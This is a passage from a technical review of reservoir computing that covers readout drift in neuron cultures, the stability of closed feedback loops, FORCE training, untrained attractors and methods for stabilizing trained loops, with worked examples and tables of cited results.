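Guessing would score about 10 percent. The right-hand column shows that the responses still separated the digits almost as well on Day 3 as on Day 1, so most of the old classifier's drop in accuracy came from a mismatch between its weights and the new responses. The size of the drop is uncertain because the standard deviation across the three cultures was 19 percentage points on Day 3.

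Under heavier use, a readout can lose accuracy within hours. In *Computing with Living Neurons*, Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026) gave mouse motor neurons 3,600 labeled light patterns of ten types in one hour, fitted a linear readout to 128 recording channels and then left it fixed for 12 hours of testing. In more than 200 experiments, accuracy peaked within the first one to two hours, averaging about 80 percent for the best class of cultures, and then fell markedly in all of them. About two hours after training, the responses to different patterns still followed separate paths in a low-dimensional summary of the activity, but by about four hours the paths overlapped. This suggests that the cultures were losing the information that distinguished the patterns, though some of it may have survived in dimensions that the summary left out.

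Kim and colleagues slowed the decline by stimulating the cultures with a faint background light that rose and fell once per second, in time with the inputs. The light made the cultures' bursts of activity more regular, and the readout stayed above 60 percent accuracy for about six hours, up to 3.5 times as long as without it. After that, the cultures gradually stopped responding to rapid pulses, a loss that no readout can repair.

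Changes in the substrate can also improve performance. Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023) used a brain organoid, a small three-dimensional culture of brain tissue, as what they call an adaptive reservoir. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a review, reports that speech recognition accuracy rose from about 51 to 78 percent with training, and that the stimulation remodeled the connections inside the organoid. This isn't readout-only training, since f changed too.

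Neural activity in intact brains also drifts. In recordings from posterior parietal cortex, *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* found that a linear decoder fitted on one day did worse on days further from it. Brain-computer interfaces use decoders of this kind to translate neural activity into actions such as moving a cursor, and operators often have to recalibrate the decoders.

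The damage from drift depends partly on which readout weights training produced. Suppose two neurons both carry a signal s during training, so that x₁ = x₂ = s. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (2, −1) and (0, 1) all reproduce s perfectly. If the first neuron's response later falls by half, the four readouts output 0.5s, 0.75s, 0 and s, respectively. Nothing in the training data identifies the last one as the safest. Ridge regression favors equal weights here, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

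If drift changes a state by δ, the output changes by Wδ, so drift inside the null space of W does not immediately change the output. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, simulated networks in which almost every neuron changed what it responded to while a few weighted sums of their activity kept behaving as before, so a linear readout of those sums would remain valid. The tests on cultures and on parietal cortex show that real drift does not always leave the output unchanged.

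When the drift amounts to a change of coordinates, a correction to the readout can undo it. If a matrix T converts each new state z into the corresponding old state x = Tz, the readout WT gives the original output. Kim and colleagues applied this idea to move a readout between cultures. They used a new culture's responses to a small set of inputs to estimate the conversion, then transferred the readout from a fully trained culture and refined it with labeled examples. Within about ten minutes, the transferred readout was more accurate than the best readout trained from scratch on the new culture, and after an hour its accuracy was about 20 percent higher. The two cultures must have similar dynamics, and the method still needs recordings from the new one.

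## What happens when the readout's output is fed back as input

Because feedback makes the readout's weights part of the dynamics, a small error in fitting them can decide whether activity fades or grows.

The effect appears even in a one-variable system, x′ = −x + u, where x′ is the rate of change of x and u is the input. Without input, x decays to zero. Suppose a constant input of 1 holds x at 1 during training, and the target output is also 1. The fitted readout y = wx then has w = 1. Feeding y back as u gives x′ = (w − 1)x. If w is exactly 1, x stays constant. If w = 0.99, x decays slowly to zero, and if w = 1.01, it grows without limit, doubling about every 69 units of time. Both of the inexact readouts are within 1 percent of the target on the training data.

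### The feedback term

A linear reservoir with n variables obeys

x′ = Fx + Gu

where F holds the fixed internal connections and G the fixed input weights. Setting u = Wx turns this into

x′ = (F + GW)x

The eigenvalues of F + GW determine whether the loop is stable. A real eigenvalue λ corresponds to a pattern of activity whose size changes as e^(λt), and a complex pair a ± bi corresponds to an oscillation of frequency b whose size changes as e^(at). All activity dies out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, but some small deviation grows if any eigenvalue has a positive real part.

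With one input and one output, GW has rank one. Each of its columns is a multiple of G, so the feedback can push the state only along G. In a reservoir of 1,000 units, F has a million entries, while W has a thousand. Nonlinear networks follow the same algebra. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, point out that each feedback loop from a readout amounts to adding a rank-one matrix to the random connections. As *full-FORCE* notes, this added matrix is also tied to the output weights, so training cannot adjust one without the other. (A low-rank adapter adds a matrix product of the same form to a frozen network, but training sets both of its factors.)

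A low-rank change can still have large effects. If the input reaches every mode of the reservoir, a property called controllability, an engineer can choose W to put all n eigenvalues anywhere, as long as complex ones come in conjugate pairs. Feedback cannot alter modes that the input does not reach. For example, if F is diagonal with entries −1 and −2, and G = (1, 0), the second variable decays at rate 2 whatever W is.

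### Universal computation through feedback

Maass, Joshi and Sontag proved in *Computational Aspects of Feedback in Neural Circuits* that a fixed circuit with suitable feedback and readout can reproduce any system in a very broad class. Such circuits can carry out any digital computation if they have several feedback loops.

The systems to be reproduced have the form

z⁽ⁿ⁾ = R(z, z′, …, z⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾) + u

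so the nth derivative of z is any smooth function R of z and its lower derivatives, plus an external input u. The proof rests on a circuit in which each variable is the rate of change of the one before it: x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = x₃ and so on, up to xₙ′ = v. Setting v = R(x₁, …, xₙ) + u makes x₁ obey the target equation exactly. With two variables and no external input, the feedback v = −x₁ produces a sine wave, and v = −sin x₁ produces the motion of a pendulum. The circuit is the same in both cases.

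The theorem extends this to every circuit that feedback and a change of coordinates can turn into such a chain. One example is a set of units that all receive the input and decay independently at different rates. Whether a network of standard form qualifies depends on its weights.

The theorem holds only if the feedback is exact and the circuit is free of noise. The feedback and the readout may also have to be nonlinear functions of the state, since a linear reservoir with linear feedback remains linear. Maass, Joshi and Sontag argue that linear feedback is often enough in a large nonlinear circuit, because the neurons already compute many nonlinear combinations of their inputs. Their simulations support this, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem also does not show that regression on recorded data will find the right feedback.

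Noise removes part of this power. An exact real number can store unlimited information in its digits, but noise wipes out all but the first few, so the circuit can store only a finite number of bits. A second theorem shows that feedback can still implement any finite state machine, a device that switches among a fixed set of internal states as inputs arrive. That is still considerable power, since every existing digital computer is a finite state machine.

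In this construction, each state of the machine has its own output, which should be 1 when the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise. The ideal output functions are flat around these values, so they still give exactly 0 or 1 when the signals fed back are wrong by up to 1/4, and errors do not accumulate. This requires bounded noise and enough time between the inputs that trigger a switch. The trained outputs must also stay within 1/4 of the ideal functions at every moment, including in situations that arise only in closed loop, and a small average error on training data does not guarantee this.

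In simulations with 600 noisy spiking neurons, ordinary training achieved some of this. Eight trained neurons stored one bit by firing at 40 Hz or staying silent. The bit recorded which of two input streams had most recently contained a burst. During training, Maass, Joshi and Sontag fed back a noisy version of the correct output so that the neurons learned to correct errors instead of amplifying them.

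*Learning universal computations with spikes* (Thalmeier, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2015) develops spiking networks that can learn tasks requiring memory or self-sustained activity. *Feedback-Driven Recurrent Quantum Neural Network Universality* (Gonon, Martínez-Peña and Ortega, 2026) proves a universality theorem for quantum networks with feedback. The theorem allows training to adjust every circuit parameter, so it gives no guarantee for training the readout alone.

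### Training with the loop closed

A widely used practical method is FORCE learning, which Sussillo and Abbott introduced in 2009. Unlike teacher forcing, FORCE feeds back the network's own output from the start and corrects the weights so quickly that this output stays close to the target. If r is the vector of the units' activity and f the target, each step computes

e = wᵀr − f

P ← P − (P r rᵀ P) / (1 + rᵀ P r)

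w ← w − e P r

Here e is the error before the correction. The matrix P starts as I/β and shrinks in directions where activity has already appeared, so later corrections change the weights less in those directions. If the list of states is fixed and w starts at 0, this procedure gives exactly the ridge solution with penalty β. But in FORCE, the states come from a network running on its own slightly wrong output. If the current weights make small deviations grow, the resulting errors appear during training, and the next corrections can reduce them.

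*Supervised learning in spiking neural networks with FORCE training* reports that a network of non-spiking units learned a 5 Hz sine wave and then produced it unaided, with slight errors in frequency and amplitude. *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks* found that training networks of 2,000 neurons failed when the random internal connections were too strong or when the training period contained only one cycle of the target, and worked less well for faster sine waves. Feedback from the readout remains standard in this line of work, according to *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026).

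### Why an exact fit does not settle stability

*The internal model principle in reservoir computing* (Saqib and Padoan, 2026) explains why a readout can fit its training signal perfectly and still fail in closed loop. The principle, which comes from control theory, states that a controller can hold an output on target against a class of signals only if it contains a model of the system that generates them.

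Their analysis begins with a signal generator, a linear system with state z:

z′ = Sz, v = Lz

The generator produces the signal v, which drives the reservoir during training. For a sine wave of frequency 1, the generator has two variables, with z₁′ = z₂, z₂′ = −z₁ and v = z₁. Starting from (1, 0), it produces v = cos t. The readout must reproduce the current value of v from the reservoir's state, so that its output can later replace v as the input.

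Next comes the state of the driven reservoir. Suppose that x = Πz for some fixed matrix Π. Then x′ = ΠSz, while the reservoir's own equation gives x′ = FΠz + GLz. The two agree for every z if

FΠ + GL = ΠS

This is a Sylvester equation. It has exactly one solution because F's modes all decay and the generator's modes neither grow nor decay. If the reservoir starts away from Πz, its deviation ε = x − Πz obeys ε′ = Fε and decays to zero. After a start-up period, the reservoir's state is therefore a fixed linear function of the generator's state. In control engineering, an observer is a system that recovers another system's state from that other system's output, and *A KKL Observer Perspective on Reservoir Computing* (2026) independently interprets reservoirs as observers.

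The readout is exact if WΠ = L. Its error is then Wε, which also dies out. Closing the loop with such a readout gives

(F + GW)Π = FΠ + GL = ΠS

so on states of the form Πz, the loop moves exactly as the generator does. The trained reservoir now contains a model of the signal's source and can continue the signal without input.

The exact readout condition constrains only the states visited in training. For one signal from a generator with ν variables, it sets ν equations for the n readout weights, so a reservoir of 1,000 units that learns one sine wave has two equations for 1,000 weights. The closed loop has n eigenvalues, of which ν match the generator's. The other n − ν, called transverse eigenvalues, govern how deviations from the training states evolve. Saqib and Padoan show that if the input reaches every mode, the transverse eigenvalues can take any values (complex ones in conjugate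 pairs) while the readout stays exact. The loop can therefore be stable or unstable even when the fit is perfect.

### A worked example

Saqib and Padoan illustrate this with three variables, F = −diag(1, 2, 3) and G = (1, 1, 1), driven by the sine wave of frequency 1. The Sylvester equation gives a matrix Π with rows (1/2, −1/2), (2/5, −1/5) and (3/10, −1/10). A readout W = (w₁, w₂, w₃) is exact if

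w₁/2 + 2w₂/5 + 3w₃/10 = 1

w₁/2 + w₂/5 + w₃/10 = 0

With two equations and three unknowns, the solutions form a line:

W = (−25, 40, 45)/17 + κN, where N = (1, −5, 5)/√51

N is perpendicular to every state of the form Πz, so while the reservoir follows the sine wave, changing κ does not affect the output.

Changing κ does affect the closed loop. The eigenvalues of F + GW add up to its trace, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 6. Two of them are i and −i, which produce the sine wave and cancel in the sum. The third is therefore

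λ = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 6 = −42/17 + κ/√51

It becomes positive when κ exceeds 42√51/17, or about 17.6. All four readouts below have zero error once the start-up deviation has died out.

| Readout W | κ | Transverse eigenvalue λ |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 5) | 3.4 | −2 |
| (0, −5, 10) | 10.5 | −1 |
| (1, −10, 15) | 17.6 | 0 |
| (2, −15, 20) | 24.8 | 1 |

Saqib and Padoan compared exact readouts with λ = −1 and λ = 0.3 by moving the starting state 0.05 off the trained path in the transverse direction. Such a deviation shrinks to a twentieth of its size in three units of time at λ = −1, but at λ = 0.3 it grows twentyfold in ten units, or about one and a half cycles of the sine wave.

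### How the training data select κ

Once the reservoir follows the generator, its state has no component along N, so only data from the start-up period contain information about κ. During that period, an exact readout has the error Wε(t), which depends on κ. Least squares therefore sets κ to make this error small, so the stability of the loop depends on the first few moments of the recording, however long the recording is.

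If the reservoir starts at zero, the fitted readout approaches (1, −10, 15) as the recording gets longer, so λ approaches 0. If the same reservoir receives the same signal but starts at Πz(0) + 6N, λ approaches about −2.41. In a finite recording, the start-up period also makes the fit slightly inexact, which moves the eigenvalues i and −i. The loop trained from zero was unstable for every recording length Saqib and Padoan tried, and its predictions grew. With the other start, all recordings of at least 8 time units gave a loop whose predictions faded.

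Practitioners usually discard the start-up period. In this noise-free example, plain least squares then can't determine κ at all. A ridge penalty chooses the smallest weights, which means κ = 0 and λ ≈ −2.47. (A small penalty also shifts the other two eigenvalues slightly, so the predicted sine wave slowly fades.) That is a good outcome here, but small weights do not guarantee stability. Consider the reservoir

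x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂ + 11u

x₂′ = −x₂ − u

Without input, both variables decay to zero. A constant input of 1 brings the state to (1, −1), and the smallest weights that turn this state into an output of 1 are (1/2, −1/2). When the output is fed back as input, these weights produce the eigenvalues 0 and 4, so a typical small deviation grows about 55-fold per unit of time.

### Infinite gain at the learned frequency

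The sine-wave predictor is not robust, even with a good value of κ, because its eigenvalues, i and −i, are those of an undamped oscillator. A disturbance at the oscillator's frequency adds a little to the oscillation in every cycle. Control engineers say that the system has infinite gain at that frequency.

For the readout (0, −5, 10), adding 0.01 sin t to the input produces an error that grows by about 0.035 per unit of time. The error becomes as large as the signal after about 28 units, or four and a half cycles. Adding 0.01 sin 2t instead produces an error that stays below 0.09. More training data cannot remove this growth, because a linear loop must have these two eigenvalues to continue the sine wave forever, and a loop that damped errors at this frequency would damp the signal too.

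A linear reservoir with a linear readout can predict a signal exactly only if some linear system with finitely many variables could have generated it, as with a finite sum of sine waves. For nonlinear reservoirs and generators, Saqib and Padoan prove a local version of the synchronization result. Near a resting state, the reservoir's state becomes a fixed nonlinear function of the generator's state.

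Knowing the source of the signal can remove the free directions altogether. For a frictionless pendulum with angle u, Saqib and Padoan designed this reservoir:

x₁′ = x₂ + k₁(u − x₁)

x₂′ = −sin u + k₂(u − x₁)

When the pendulum drives the reservoir, x₁ and x₂ converge to the pendulum's angle and velocity at a rate set by k₁ and k₂. The readout is x₁. Feeding it back as input, so that u = x₁, makes the correction terms vanish and leaves the pendulum's own equations. The reservoir has as many variables as the pendulum, so there are no transverse eigenvalues. This depends on designing the reservoir with knowledge of the pendulum, which an engineer who can train only the readout of an existing substrate cannot do.

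### Holding one constant output

Nonlinear networks can be unstable in closed loop even when their only task is to hold one constant output. For example, a single unit with x′ = −x + y and readout y = n tanh(x), where n is the trained weight, can be trained to output 1. Feeding in the correct output during training holds x at 1, so the fit gives n = 1/tanh(1), or about 1.31. The closed loop is stable there, because raising x by 10 percent raises the output by only about 5 percent, and x falls back. But because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), training has also created a stable state at −1, called an untrained attractor because it was never a target.

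If the unit instead responds as max(0, x − 0.1), a 10 percent rise in x raises the output by 11 percent, and the deviation grows. *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rivkind and Barak, 2015) derives the same contrast for large random networks without external input. When such a network learns a single constant output by least squares, the target state is always stable with tanh units and always unstable with units that respond linearly above a positive threshold, although both kinds of network fit the target exactly. Learning several outputs can make a target state unstable even with tanh units. In one tanh network trained to hold 0.5, 1 and 1.5, small deviations from the state at 0.5 grew as oscillations.

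*A geometrical analysis of global stability in trained feedback networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2018) adds a constant external input to the task. Each unit receives the feedback through one fixed random weight and the external input through another. Many readouts give the right output in this setting, and they differ in how closely their weights align with the feedback weights and the external input weights.

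| Pattern that the readout follows | Behavior in closed loop |
|---|---|
| Feedback weights only | Two stable outputs, usually including the target |
| The part of the external input not shared with the feedback weights | One stable output, the target |
| Both | The target is unstable in some ranges; large targets bring a second stable output |

Least squares produces a readout of the mixed kind. In simulations with 3,000 tanh units, the network had a second stable output when the target was large, and it reached that output from some starting states. When the two patterns were nearly parallel, some small negative targets were unstable, and the output moved away from them immediately. A fully stable readout existed even then, as long as the patterns were not exactly parallel. Least squares did not find it because the training condition is a single equation for 3,000 weights and does not include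 stability.

For example, this instability arises in a single unit with x′ = −x + y + 1 and a target output of −1.2. In training, x settles at −0.2, where tanh(x) is also about −0.2, so the readout needs a weight of about 6.1 to reach the target. In closed loop, this large weight makes a small deviation grow more than a hundredfold per unit of time. The output ends up near 6.1 or −6.1, depending on the direction of the initial deviation.

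FORCE did better in the larger networks, where it found locally stable readouts in cases where least squares did not, by giving more weight to the unshared part of the external input. For large targets, many of the networks still had a second stable output. When the two patterns were exactly parallel, FORCE often failed as well. Patterns drawn at random are rarely close to parallel, but they can be if the weights have a large average value.

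The output can also be steady while the internal activity is not. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) found a regime in which every unit fluctuates chaotically around its own average, yet the weighted sum that returns as feedback stays constant. In a network of N units, each unit contributes only about 1/N of the sum, so nearly independent fluctuations mostly cancel. The fluctuation left in the sum shrinks roughly as 1/√N, and is about 2 percent of a single unit's fluctuation when N = 3,000. Rivkind and Barak found a related effect in tanh networks close to the edge of chaos, where the output settled in a limited time after a disturbance while the settling time of the internal activity grew without bound.

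However, standard training seldom produces the fully chaotic case. According to Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, training typically fails to converge unless the target signal is strong enough to suppress the chaos.

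## Untrained attractors and methods for stabilizing the closed loop

Feedback gave the tanh unit trained to output 1 a second stable state at −1. A similar neuron in discrete time makes this problem, and the possible remedies, easy to study. Let

x(t+1) = tanh(0.5x(t) + u(t))

and let the task be to hold the output at 0.8586. During training, a constant input of 0.8586 brings x to 0.8586 as well, because tanh(1.5 × 0.8586) = 0.8586, so the readout u = x fits exactly. Feeding it back gives x(t+1) = tanh(1.5x(t)). Near the target, each step shrinks a small deviation to about 39 percent of its size. But from any negative starting state the loop settles at −0.8586, which no training example contained.

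An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from all nearby states and stays in once there. It can be a single resting state, a repeating cycle or a chaotic set. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. In this loop, the positive numbers are the basin of 0.8586 and the negative numbers are the basin of −0.8586. In *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer*, O'Hagan, Keane and Flynn (2025) call an attractor untrained if it was absent from training and did not develop out of a trained attractor as the reservoir's settings varied.

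The neuron's second attractor is again a mirror image of the first. Adding the squares of the state's entries to the readout breaks the symmetry that produces this mirror image. O'Hagan and colleagues added these squares in all their networks and still found many untrained attractors.

### How often they appear

*Multifunctionality in a Reservoir Computer* (2020) was the first paper to report untrained attractors. The reservoir's readout had learned two chaotic attractors at once, and starting the trained reservoir from 1,000 random states revealed a stable resting state between them. Weighting the two training sets 55 to 45 produced a second resting state.

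O'Hagan and colleagues measured how common such attractors are. They built reservoirs of 100 tanh neurons from 50 random connection matrices and rescaled each to a series of spectral radii. The spectral radius, the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues, sets how strongly past activity feeds into present activity. They fitted each readout by ridge regression to 100 time units of the Lorenz system, closed the loop and started it from 100 random states. They counted a reconstruction as good if the output stayed in the right range and its peaks followed the Lorenz pattern, and as poor if only the range was right.

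| Spectral radius | Result across the 50 networks |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only untrained attractors, in every network |
| 0.05 | Mostly a poor reconstruction alongside untrained attractors |
| 0.1 | First networks with a poor reconstruction and no untrained attractor |
| 0.2 | First networks with a good reconstruction and no untrained attractor |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Most often a good reconstruction alone |
| 0.7 to 1.1 | Good and poor reconstructions about equally likely; a growing number of networks with only untrained attractors |
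| Above 1.1 | Mostly poor reconstructions |

The spectral radius needed to remove the untrained attractors also depended on the random matrix. Some networks lost them at a small radius, while one needed a value above 0.9. Finding no untrained attractors in 100 random starts doesn't prove that none exist. If a basin covers 1 percent of the sampled states, all 100 starts will miss it 37 percent of the time. If it covers 3 percent, they will all miss it about 5 percent of the time.

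In one network, at spectral radii between 0.1 and 0.325, the output followed a Lorenz-like path temporarily before the state left it for an untrained attractor. This transient could last so long that O'Hagan and colleagues had to extend the simulation to 30,000 time units, about 300 times the length of the usual test, to find out whether the reconstruction was permanent. The reconstruction became permanent, and good, only at a spectral radius of 0.325. The network could therefore have passed a test of ordinary length at settings where it would later fail.

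Physical reservoirs also have untrained attractors. O'Hagan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Terajima and colleagues trained a soft robot to perform two motions, a rapid crawl and a shake. The robot also had five other stable motions that it had not been trained to perform.

### Adding training data

O'Hagan and colleagues also tested whether more data removes untrained attractors. Their source system follows a cycle that repeats after one loop, then two, then four as one of the system's parameters changes (periods 1, 2 and 4). They added a constant b to every neuron's input as a control setting, and trained one readout to produce the period-1 cycle at b = −0.2 and the period-4 cycle at b = 0.2. Ideally, the reservoir would pass through the period-2 cycle between these settings. But when b was between about −0.04 and −0.024, no attractor derived from either trained cycle survived,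 and the output went to an untrained resting state.

Adding the period-2 cycle at b = 0 to the training data moved the gap to between b = 0.06 and b = 0.12 and widened it. With training cycles at five values of b, the reservoir matched the source system somewhat better at the values in between, but a gap remained, filled by another untrained attractor. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the data, because the original reservoir failed on the larger training sets and O'Hagan and colleagues retuned its spectral radius and input strength each time. The comparisons still show that a good fit at five values of b can leave a gap between two of them.

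Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026), in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, found something similar with a network of coupled oscillators. Their chaotic target has no resting state, but the trained loop had one. Adding recordings of the target approaching its attractor to the training data shifted this resting state but did not remove it. The loop did not settle there in their runs, so the resting state was not an untrained attractor, but it was still a feature of the dynamics that was absent from the data.

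### Boundedness and the comparison with chatbots

O'Hagan and colleagues attribute untrained attractors to the bounded activity of tanh neurons, which stays between −1 and 1. When a reconstruction fails, the state can't grow without bound, so it has to settle into some other attractor. They conclude that untrained attractors are an intrinsic feature of bounded learning systems, and conjecture that any such system "has the capacity to create complete confabulations".

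The argument works when the trained behavior is unstable or missing. When the trained behavior is stable, the state already has somewhere to go, and boundedness does not imply a second destination. The single neuron provides a counterexample once its readout includes a constant term. The readout

u = 0.8586 + w(x − 0.8586)

fits the training data exactly for every w, and the neuron is bounded in every case.

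| w | Where the loop settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8586 from every start |
| 0.8 | 0.8586 from every start |
| 0.9 | 0.8586 or about −0.74 |
| 1 | 0.8586 or −0.8586 |

The second attractor appears when w passes about 0.85, so a bounded system may have an untrained attractor under one exact readout and none under another. The conjecture still holds if "capacity" means only that some training outcome would produce an untrained attractor, but this claim is much weaker than saying every trained system has one.

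In psychology, "confabulation" means filling gaps in memory with false information. O'Hagan and colleagues compare an untrained attractor to a chatbot citing a paper that does not exist. Both are outputs that training did not call for, and more training data may not prevent them. But an untrained attractor is a loop's long-run behavior without outside input, whereas a chatbot answering a question can invent a citation in its first line and then write accurately for pages. Many untrained attractors are also easy to recognize as wrong, such as a constant output in place of Lorenz chaos. The experiments involved only reservoirs.

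Repetitive text is a closer parallel. If a language model with a finite context window always picks the top-scoring token and never stops, it must eventually repeat itself, because it has only finitely many possible contexts. Like an untrained attractor, the resulting loop need not have been in the training data.

### Measuring stability

When a linear loop continues a sine wave, its transverse eigenvalues determine whether deviations from the trained path grow, and an exact fit does not constrain these eigenvalues. Around a chaotic attractor, the growth rate varies from point to point, so researchers use Lyapunov exponents, which average it along the trajectory. The Lorenz system's exponents are 0.91, 0 and −14.57. The first means that the distance between two nearby points on the attractor grows about 2.5-fold per unit of time on average, and a faithful copy should reproduce this rate.

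A closed loop with 300 neurons has 300 Lyapunov exponents. *Slow-spectrum preshaping for reservoir computing* (Oishi, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) computes them along the states that the reservoir visited in training and removes the three that belong to the target. The other 297 are the transverse Lyapunov exponents. If all are negative, small deviations from the reconstructed attractor die out on average. If any is positive, the output eventually leaves the attractor, even if the reservoir formed a perfect copy of it during training.

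In one test, standard reservoirs received only one of the Lorenz system's three variables. Their predictions stayed accurate for an average of 5.11 Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e. But the closed loop's second Lyapunov exponent, which should be 0, was between -0.1 and 0.1 in only 3 of 20 networks and was often large and positive. This strongly suggests that one of the transverse exponents was positive.

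Negative transverse exponents describe only small deviations, so they do not rule out untrained attractors. In the neuron with u = x, the exponent at the target is log 0.39, or about −0.93, but every negative starting state leads to the wrong output.

A Lyapunov function can establish how large a deviation is safe. It assigns a number to each state, like the height of a ball in a bowl, and the proof shows that this number always falls. If the distance to a resting state shrinks everywhere within a radius c, every start within c leads to that state. *Stability Analysis of Reservoir Computers Dynamics via Lyapunov Functions* (Shirin, Klickstein and Sorrentino, 2019) derives such a radius for reservoirs without input. In one example, two units each follow r′ = −3r + 4r² − r³, and the coupling between them only rotates the state. The distance from zero shrinks as long as −3 + 4r − r² is negative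 for both units, which holds while each r is below 1, so the safe radius is 1. Changing the coefficient 4 to 1 makes the expression negative for every r, so every start is safe.

This calculation changes neither the readout nor the substrate. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the true basin may be much larger than the estimate. It also covers only the reservoir before feedback, so the trained loop needs its own calculation. For the neuron with u = x, the distance to 0.8586 shrinks from every positive start, so the safe radius is 0.8586. The other attractor remains, so an operator has to ensure that no disturbance pushes the state below zero.

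### Noise and penalties in readout training

Adding noise to the input during training changes only the readout. In the neuron with a constant term, noise scatters x around its usual value while the target stays at 0.8586. Because the target doesn't vary with x, least squares now gives w = 0, which leaves the trained attractor as the only one.

More generally, if noise shifts the recorded state x by a random amount δ with mean zero, the average squared error becomes

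‖Wx − y‖² + average of ‖Wδ‖²

The second term penalizes readouts that respond strongly to state changes caused by input errors. Ridge regression penalizes large weights equally in all directions, whether or not feedback errors push the state in those directions.

Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, tested this on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes patterns that are chaotic in space and time. Reservoirs trained without regularization were unstable in closed loop. Those trained with noise appeared to stay stable indefinitely, and their long-run statistics were very close to the true system's. Wikner and colleagues also introduced a penalty that approximates the effect of many small, independent noises without drawing random numbers. It worked as well as noise, and its strength was easier to tune. Both methods gave considerably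 more accurate predictions than the other kinds of regularization tested.

No theorem supports this success. Wikner and colleagues call the reasoning "only heuristic", because the readout learns to correct errors in open loop but must correct them in closed loop. Small noise also produces training examples only near the original path, so it provides no evidence about attractors farther away. Stronger noise would reach farther, but it would also push the readout toward ignoring real differences between inputs. For example, with w = 0 the neuron's readout no longer responds to its state, so it can hold a constant but can't follow a target that varies.

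### Changes to the substrate

Tuning the spectral radius changes the reservoir, so it isn't an option for someone who has to use a given substrate. No single value works well in every case, either. *Attractor reconstruction with reservoir computers* (2024) reports that small spectral radii generally work better, because deviations in the driven reservoir must decay considerably faster than the rate given by the target's most negative Lyapunov exponent. In the experiments by O'Hagan and colleagues, however, the smallest values were the worst. When their reservoir has no recurrent connections, its deviations decay at a rate of 10 per unit of time, which is slower than the Lorenz system's 14.57. The reservoir could still produce good reconstructions at other settings because their test checked the range and peaks of the output and did not require the right Lyapunov exponents.

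The best spectral radius also depends on how many behaviors one readout has to support. In *Seeing double with a multifunctional reservoir computer*, Flynn, Tsachouridis and Amann (2023) trained a reservoir to trace two circles in opposite directions, with the starting state determining which one it follows. When the circles were far apart, even a small spectral radius worked. When they overlapped, the reservoir needed a larger one because it needed more memory of where it had just been. If the spectral radius was too large, the output became chaotic and could switch back and forth between the circles. When the circles coincided, only a narrow range of values worked, and there were several untrained attractors alongside the two trained ones.

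A different change to the reservoir can rule out one failure, settling into a resting state, for every readout. Zaman and colleagues arranged their oscillators in a ring and rewrote the equation of one of them so that it must keep turning whenever all the others stand still. This version performed best of the three they tried, but it lacks a form of the echo state property, because the effect of its starting state cannot fade under a constant input. If the effect did fade, a run and a delayed copy of it would converge, since both receive the same input, and the state they approached would have to be a resting state, which the rewritten equation rules out.

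Oishi, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) redesign the input weights so that training can affect only a few of the loop's modes, in *Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics*. In discrete time, a mode dies out quickly if its eigenvalue is near 0, lingers if the eigenvalue's magnitude is near 1, and grows if it is above 1. When they trained a standard 200-unit reservoir on all three Lorenz variables, feedback from the readout pushed 23 eigenvalues beyond the reservoir's original spectral radius. The Lorenz system needs only three slow modes, and the other 20 can make the reconstruction unstable.

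Let F again be the recurrent matrix, G the input weights and W the readout, so that the loop's matrix is F + GW. The design picks a small set of directions that F maps into itself and places all the columns of G inside it. In coordinates that list these directions first,

F = [F₁ F₂; 0 F₃], GW = [B₁ B₂; 0 0]

where the semicolon separates the upper rows from the lower ones. The sum still has F₃ in its lower right corner and zeros to the left of it, so the eigenvalues of F₃ remain eigenvalues of the loop whatever W is. With three directions and 200 units, 197 eigenvalues keep the small values that the designer gave them. The method deliberately gives up the controllability that would otherwise let a readout move every eigenvalue.

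Oishi and colleagues compared this design with random input weights on the Lorenz system.

| Measure | Random input weights | Designed input weights |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the attractor after a small disturbance, one example network | 71% | 100% |
| Attractor survives a small random change to the loop's weights | 26% | 93% |
| Accurate prediction in Lyapunov times, median and range over 20 networks | 12.4 (2.4 to 17.0) | 17.2 (16.7 to 17.8) |

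A second version works on a physical reservoir whose internal connections are unknown, if the engineer can measure its responses and choose how the input enters. The theorem covers only the eigenvalues of F + GW, but the actual growth rates vary with the state because of the tanh function. The disturbances in the first row were tiny, at most 0.001 per unit, so the test did not cover distant untrained attractors, which O'Hagan and colleagues searched for using random starts. The design also does not suit every target. With one fixed configuration on 134 chaotic systems, predictions stayed accurate for more than 20 Lyapunov times on 44 systems and for less than one on 46.

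It also fails when the reservoir receives only one of the Lorenz variables. Recovering the other two requires a memory of past inputs, which fade from the fast modes too quickly. Slow-spectrum preshaping fixes this by changing two eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix so that their modes fade very slowly or not at all, then directing the input into these modes. In tests by Oishi and colleagues, the loop's second Lyapunov exponent was within 0.1 of zero in 467 of 600 networks, against 16 of 100 for standard reservoirs. The method changes both the recurrent connections and the input weights, and it still requires choosing the slow eigenvalues by hand. A standard reservoir with carefully tuned settings gave the longest predictions, about 7.5 Lyapunov times, but preshaping worked well over a much wider range of settings.

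### Requiring the whole loop to contract

A contraction condition on the closed loop rules out untrained attractors everywhere. If Φ is the map from one closed-loop state to the next, the condition is that for some r below 1,

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ r‖x − x′‖ for every two states x and x′

After t steps, two runs are at most rᵗ times as far apart as they were at the start. With r = 0.9, a hundred steps reduce any difference to less than 0.003 percent of its original size. All starting states therefore lead to the same outcome, which must be a single resting state because a run also converges with a copy of itself shifted by one step.

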